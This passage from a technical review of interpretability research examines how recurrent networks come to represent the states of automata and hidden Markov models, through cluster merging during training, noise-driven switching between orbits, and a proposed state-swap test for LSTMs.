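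They also tested 20 networks per task on strings of a million symbols, although no training string was longer than 100. The networks' accuracy stayed at 100%. A standard LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita's third language, and much earlier on a language in which the network must retain the first symbol throughout the string.

The simple networks had noise and the standard LSTM didn't, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the noise. An LSTM that tracks a state correctly for 300,000 symbols also has something that works as a state for most purposes. The noise strongly favored tight, stable clusters in the simple networks, so their success is weak evidence about LSTMs trained in the usual way.

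### How training merges vectors into states

Clusters can also form without added noise. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed a simple recurrent network with 100 ReLU units while it learned to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The training data contained every sequence of up to ten symbols. After each epoch they extracted an automaton by giving every sequence its own state, then merging the states of sequences that had the same hidden vector.

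At first, small random weights gave an automaton with few states and random outputs. The automaton then grew into a complete tree, in which every training sequence had its own vector, so the network had in effect memorised the answers. Around the time the training error reached zero, vectors began to merge. Once enough had merged, the automaton became finite, and the network suddenly gave correct answers at every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

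Training did not reward success on longer sequences. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two sequences need the same output and the network gets only the first right. Moving the second sequence's vector towards the first's also moves its output in the right direction, so gradient descent tends to pull the two vectors together.

Their theory follows two nearby vectors and treats the rest of the network as a smooth map that training can adjust freely. The final distance D between the vectors is given by

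```
D² = a/2 + √(a²/4 + b²)
```

The term b is proportional to the typical difference between the correct outputs for the two sequences, over all the continuations in the training data. The term a is the initial squared distance between the vectors minus a quantity that grows with the number of those continuations. The vectors merge completely only if b is 0 and a is negative, which means that the two sequences must agree on every future output and the training data must contain enough continuations relative to the initial distance.

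In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of vectors merged, and in every pair both vectors led to the same future outputs. Small initial weights bring the vectors of longer sequences close together before training, so those merge most easily. Short sequences may keep their own vectors, and some other pairs with the same future outputs never merged, perhaps because they never came near each other. The final automaton had many more states than the two the task needs, but the extra ones were duplicates. Van Rossem and Saxe offer a reason why Muškardin and colleagues needed several clusters for each state.

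Merging also depended on the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. With too little data or large initial weights, the network still fitted the training sequences but scored no better than chance on sequences of 100 symbols. As the amount of data increased or the initial weights were made smaller, accuracy jumped to 100%. Merrill and Tsilivis had seen a milder form of the effect, in which the automata they extracted shrank after the network had already learned to classify its strings correctly.

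For data from an HMM, the formula suggests that the outcome depends on whether the process has finitely many beliefs. If it does, many sequences lead to exactly the same future probabilities, so b is 0 and their vectors can merge. On the A and B process, most pairs of sequences lead to slightly different probabilities. If a is strongly negative, D is then roughly proportional to the difference between the correct outputs, so the vectors would spread out according to their beliefs instead of collapsing into two clusters.

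Applying Van Rossem and Saxe's theory to an LSTM trained on HMM data is an extrapolation, because the theory assumes squared error and fixed correct outputs, while an HMM's symbols are drawn at random. They found similar results with tanh units and on random automata, but they didn't test an LSTM. Their theory also leaves out noise, regularisation and any interaction between more than two vectors.

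### Networks that generate HMM sequences from noise

Torre and colleagues trained simple ReLU networks to generate random sequences like those of an HMM. At each step, the network received a vector of Gaussian noise, updated its hidden vector, and computed a score for each of three output symbols. The program then used the scores to draw one symbol at random. The networks they analysed most closely had 150 units and received a noise vector of 100 numbers at each step.

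Torre and colleagues trained the networks with the *Sinkhorn divergence* because no step had a single correct output. It compares a batch of generated sequences with a batch of HMM sequences by looking for a pairing that keeps the total distance between paired sequences small. The HMMs were chains of two to five latent states, a three-state HMM in which every state can lead to every other, and a ring of four states. The trained networks closely matched the HMMs' output statistics.

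Without noise, activity converged to a single fixed point from every starting vector the team tried, so there was no separate attractor for each latent state. With noise, activity circled that point in a closed orbit whose radius grew in proportion to the noise variance.

The network moved around the orbit unevenly. Torre and colleagues measured the average time until the most likely output changed, starting from each location, and divided the space accordingly:

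| Region | Time until the most likely output changes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | more than 8 steps | Disturbances shrink, and the activity lingers |
| Kick zone | 2 to 8 steps | A few directions are unstable |
| Transition | less than 2 steps | Activity moves quickly to the next cluster |

The network's activity was mostly away from its single fixed point, so linearizing there explained little. The team computed the Jacobian along the orbit instead. They also started sets of 30 runs, each set from a single vector, with different noise in each run. Runs that started in a cluster spread apart, with some leaving the cluster and others staying. Runs that started in a transition stayed together, because by then the noise hardly affected the network's path.

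In the network for the two-state HMM, two groups of three "kick neurons" started the transitions, one group for each direction. A ReLU unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. The input to the relevant kick neurons was far below zero inside a cluster, but stayed near zero in the kick zone, where a little noise could switch them on. Two larger groups of neurons accumulated the noise over time and passed it to the kick neurons.

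To check this mechanism, Torre and colleagues started runs in each cluster and repeated them for 60 steps with exactly the same noise but with some neurons changed:

- Silencing the kick neurons trapped the network in its current cluster, and so did removing the noise that reached them through the larger groups.
- Doubling the activity of the kick neurons, or the noise that reached them, made the network overshoot the other cluster.
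- The same changes to neurons outside the noise-accumulating groups left the switching intact.

These interventions show what causes the switches but don't test whether every vector in a cluster has the same future. The spreading runs show that the exact timing of a switch depends on the noise.

For the three-state HMM and the ring, the networks had several orbits, each linking a pair of slow regions by the same mechanism. Each latent state of the three-state HMM favours a different symbol, so slow regions that match the outputs also match the latent states. The chains can show which of these the slow regions follow, because they all use the same three symbols but differ in their number of latent states. The networks had the same slow regions however many latent states the chain had.

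However, the chains differ in more than the number of latent states. To keep the chance of crossing the whole chain constant, Torre and colleagues made moves between neighbours more likely in longer chains. The average stay in a latent state follows from their formula:

| Latent states in the chain | Chance of moving to a given neighbour | Average stay at an end | Average stay in between |
|---|---|---|---|
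| 2 | 0.05 | 20 steps | |
| 3 | 0.22 | 4.5 steps | 2.2 steps |
| 4 | 0.37 | 2.7 steps | 1.4 steps |
| 5 | 0.47 | 2.1 steps | 1.1 steps |

In the five-state chain, the process leaves a middle state almost immediately. A region where activity stays for more than eight steps could hardly represent such a state, so the absence of slow regions is weaker evidence than it first appears. A better test would add latent states without shortening the time the process spends in each one.

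These networks also had no observations from which to infer a state, unlike an LSTM that predicts symbols. Torre and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple networks, GRUs and LSTMs had the same arrangement of fixed points on many tasks. An LSTM that generated sequences from noise might therefore learn a similar solution, but their experiments didn't include one.

### Swapping states in an LSTM

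The third part of the standard is a *state swap*, in which the researcher replaces the network's hidden vector with one from another sequence and lets the network continue. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the general form, an *interchange intervention*, as setting part of a model to the value it would have had on a different input.

For an LSTM and the A and B process, one could use the sequences 111 and 001. They end in the same symbol, so a difference in predictions can't come from the latest symbol alone. The belief in A is 0.95 after 111 and 0.44 after 001. The procedure would be:

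1. Run the LSTM on both sequences and save h and c from every layer.
2. In the run on 111, replace the saved vectors, or a chosen part of them, with those from 001.
3. Compare the next prediction with the one that the belief of 0.44 requires. The probability of a 1 should fall from 0.72 to 0.47.
4. Let the LSTM read more symbols, and compare again. After another 1, the probability should be 0.63, against 0.72 without the swap.

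The researcher has to replace h and c together. The output layer uses only h, so replacing c alone doesn't change the next prediction. Replacing h alone leaves the old history in c, which the next update will mix with the new h. Replacing only h can also create a combination that never occurs. For example, an entry of h can't be 0.8 when the matching entry of c is 0.2, because h is tanh(c) times a gate value below 1.

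Replacing all of h and c in every layer only checks the program, because the LSTM must then continue as it would have after 001. Smaller changes are more informative. If a cluster is a state, swapping vectors from different histories within it should leave all later predictions unchanged. A probe may read information that the network doesn't use, so one can test the directions it finds by replacing only the part of the vector along them. A random change of the same size is a useful control for both tests.

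Testing a swap requires knowing the correct prediction after the change. Emneby and colleagues chose Mess3 for their transformer because the belief and the correct output for any belief can be calculated exactly. Dai and colleagues changed the same eight directions that their probe read, so they could compare how well the probe recovered the belief with how much those directions affected predictions. They did this across HMMs with different amounts of randomness and different alphabets.

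It is easy to set the target prediction for the wrong time step. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), which studies transformers on HMM data, sets the target for a changed state according to the symbol the model is about to predict, and warns against using the target for the position after it. In the A and B process, the target probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.74 if the network should act as though the process is in A now, and 0.80 if it should act as though the process will be in A when it emits that symbol. Neither prediction occurs after any real sequence, because the belief in A never exceeds about 0.96, so vectors from real sequences are safer than an artificial vector representing certainty in A.

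Nobody seems to have published a swap of this kind on an LSTM trained on HMM data. Mikulik and colleagues came closest. They mapped states of the optimal agent to LSTM states and put these into their LSTMs, changing h and c together. However, the hidden parameters in their tasks stayed fixed, unlike the latent states of an HMM, which change over time.

Swapping internal vectors can work as a test in other networks. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines language models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of written steps. The experimenters paired problems that had the same last input but different intermediate states, then swapped the vectors between them one position at a time. A swap at the first position changed the answer in 98.7% of cases and produced the other problem's answer in 90.1%. By the sixth position, a swap produced the other problem's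 answer in only 0.5% of cases. An LSTM wouldn't show this decline, because it can't look back at earlier positions.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced part of the hidden vector in recurrent networks that control an agent. An agent usually needed about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but only about 50 when it started with the hidden vector of an agent that had already settled. Keeping only the main directions from a canonical correlation analysis and randomising the rest still gave about 50 steps. Randomising those directions and keeping everything else raised the number to about 250 again.
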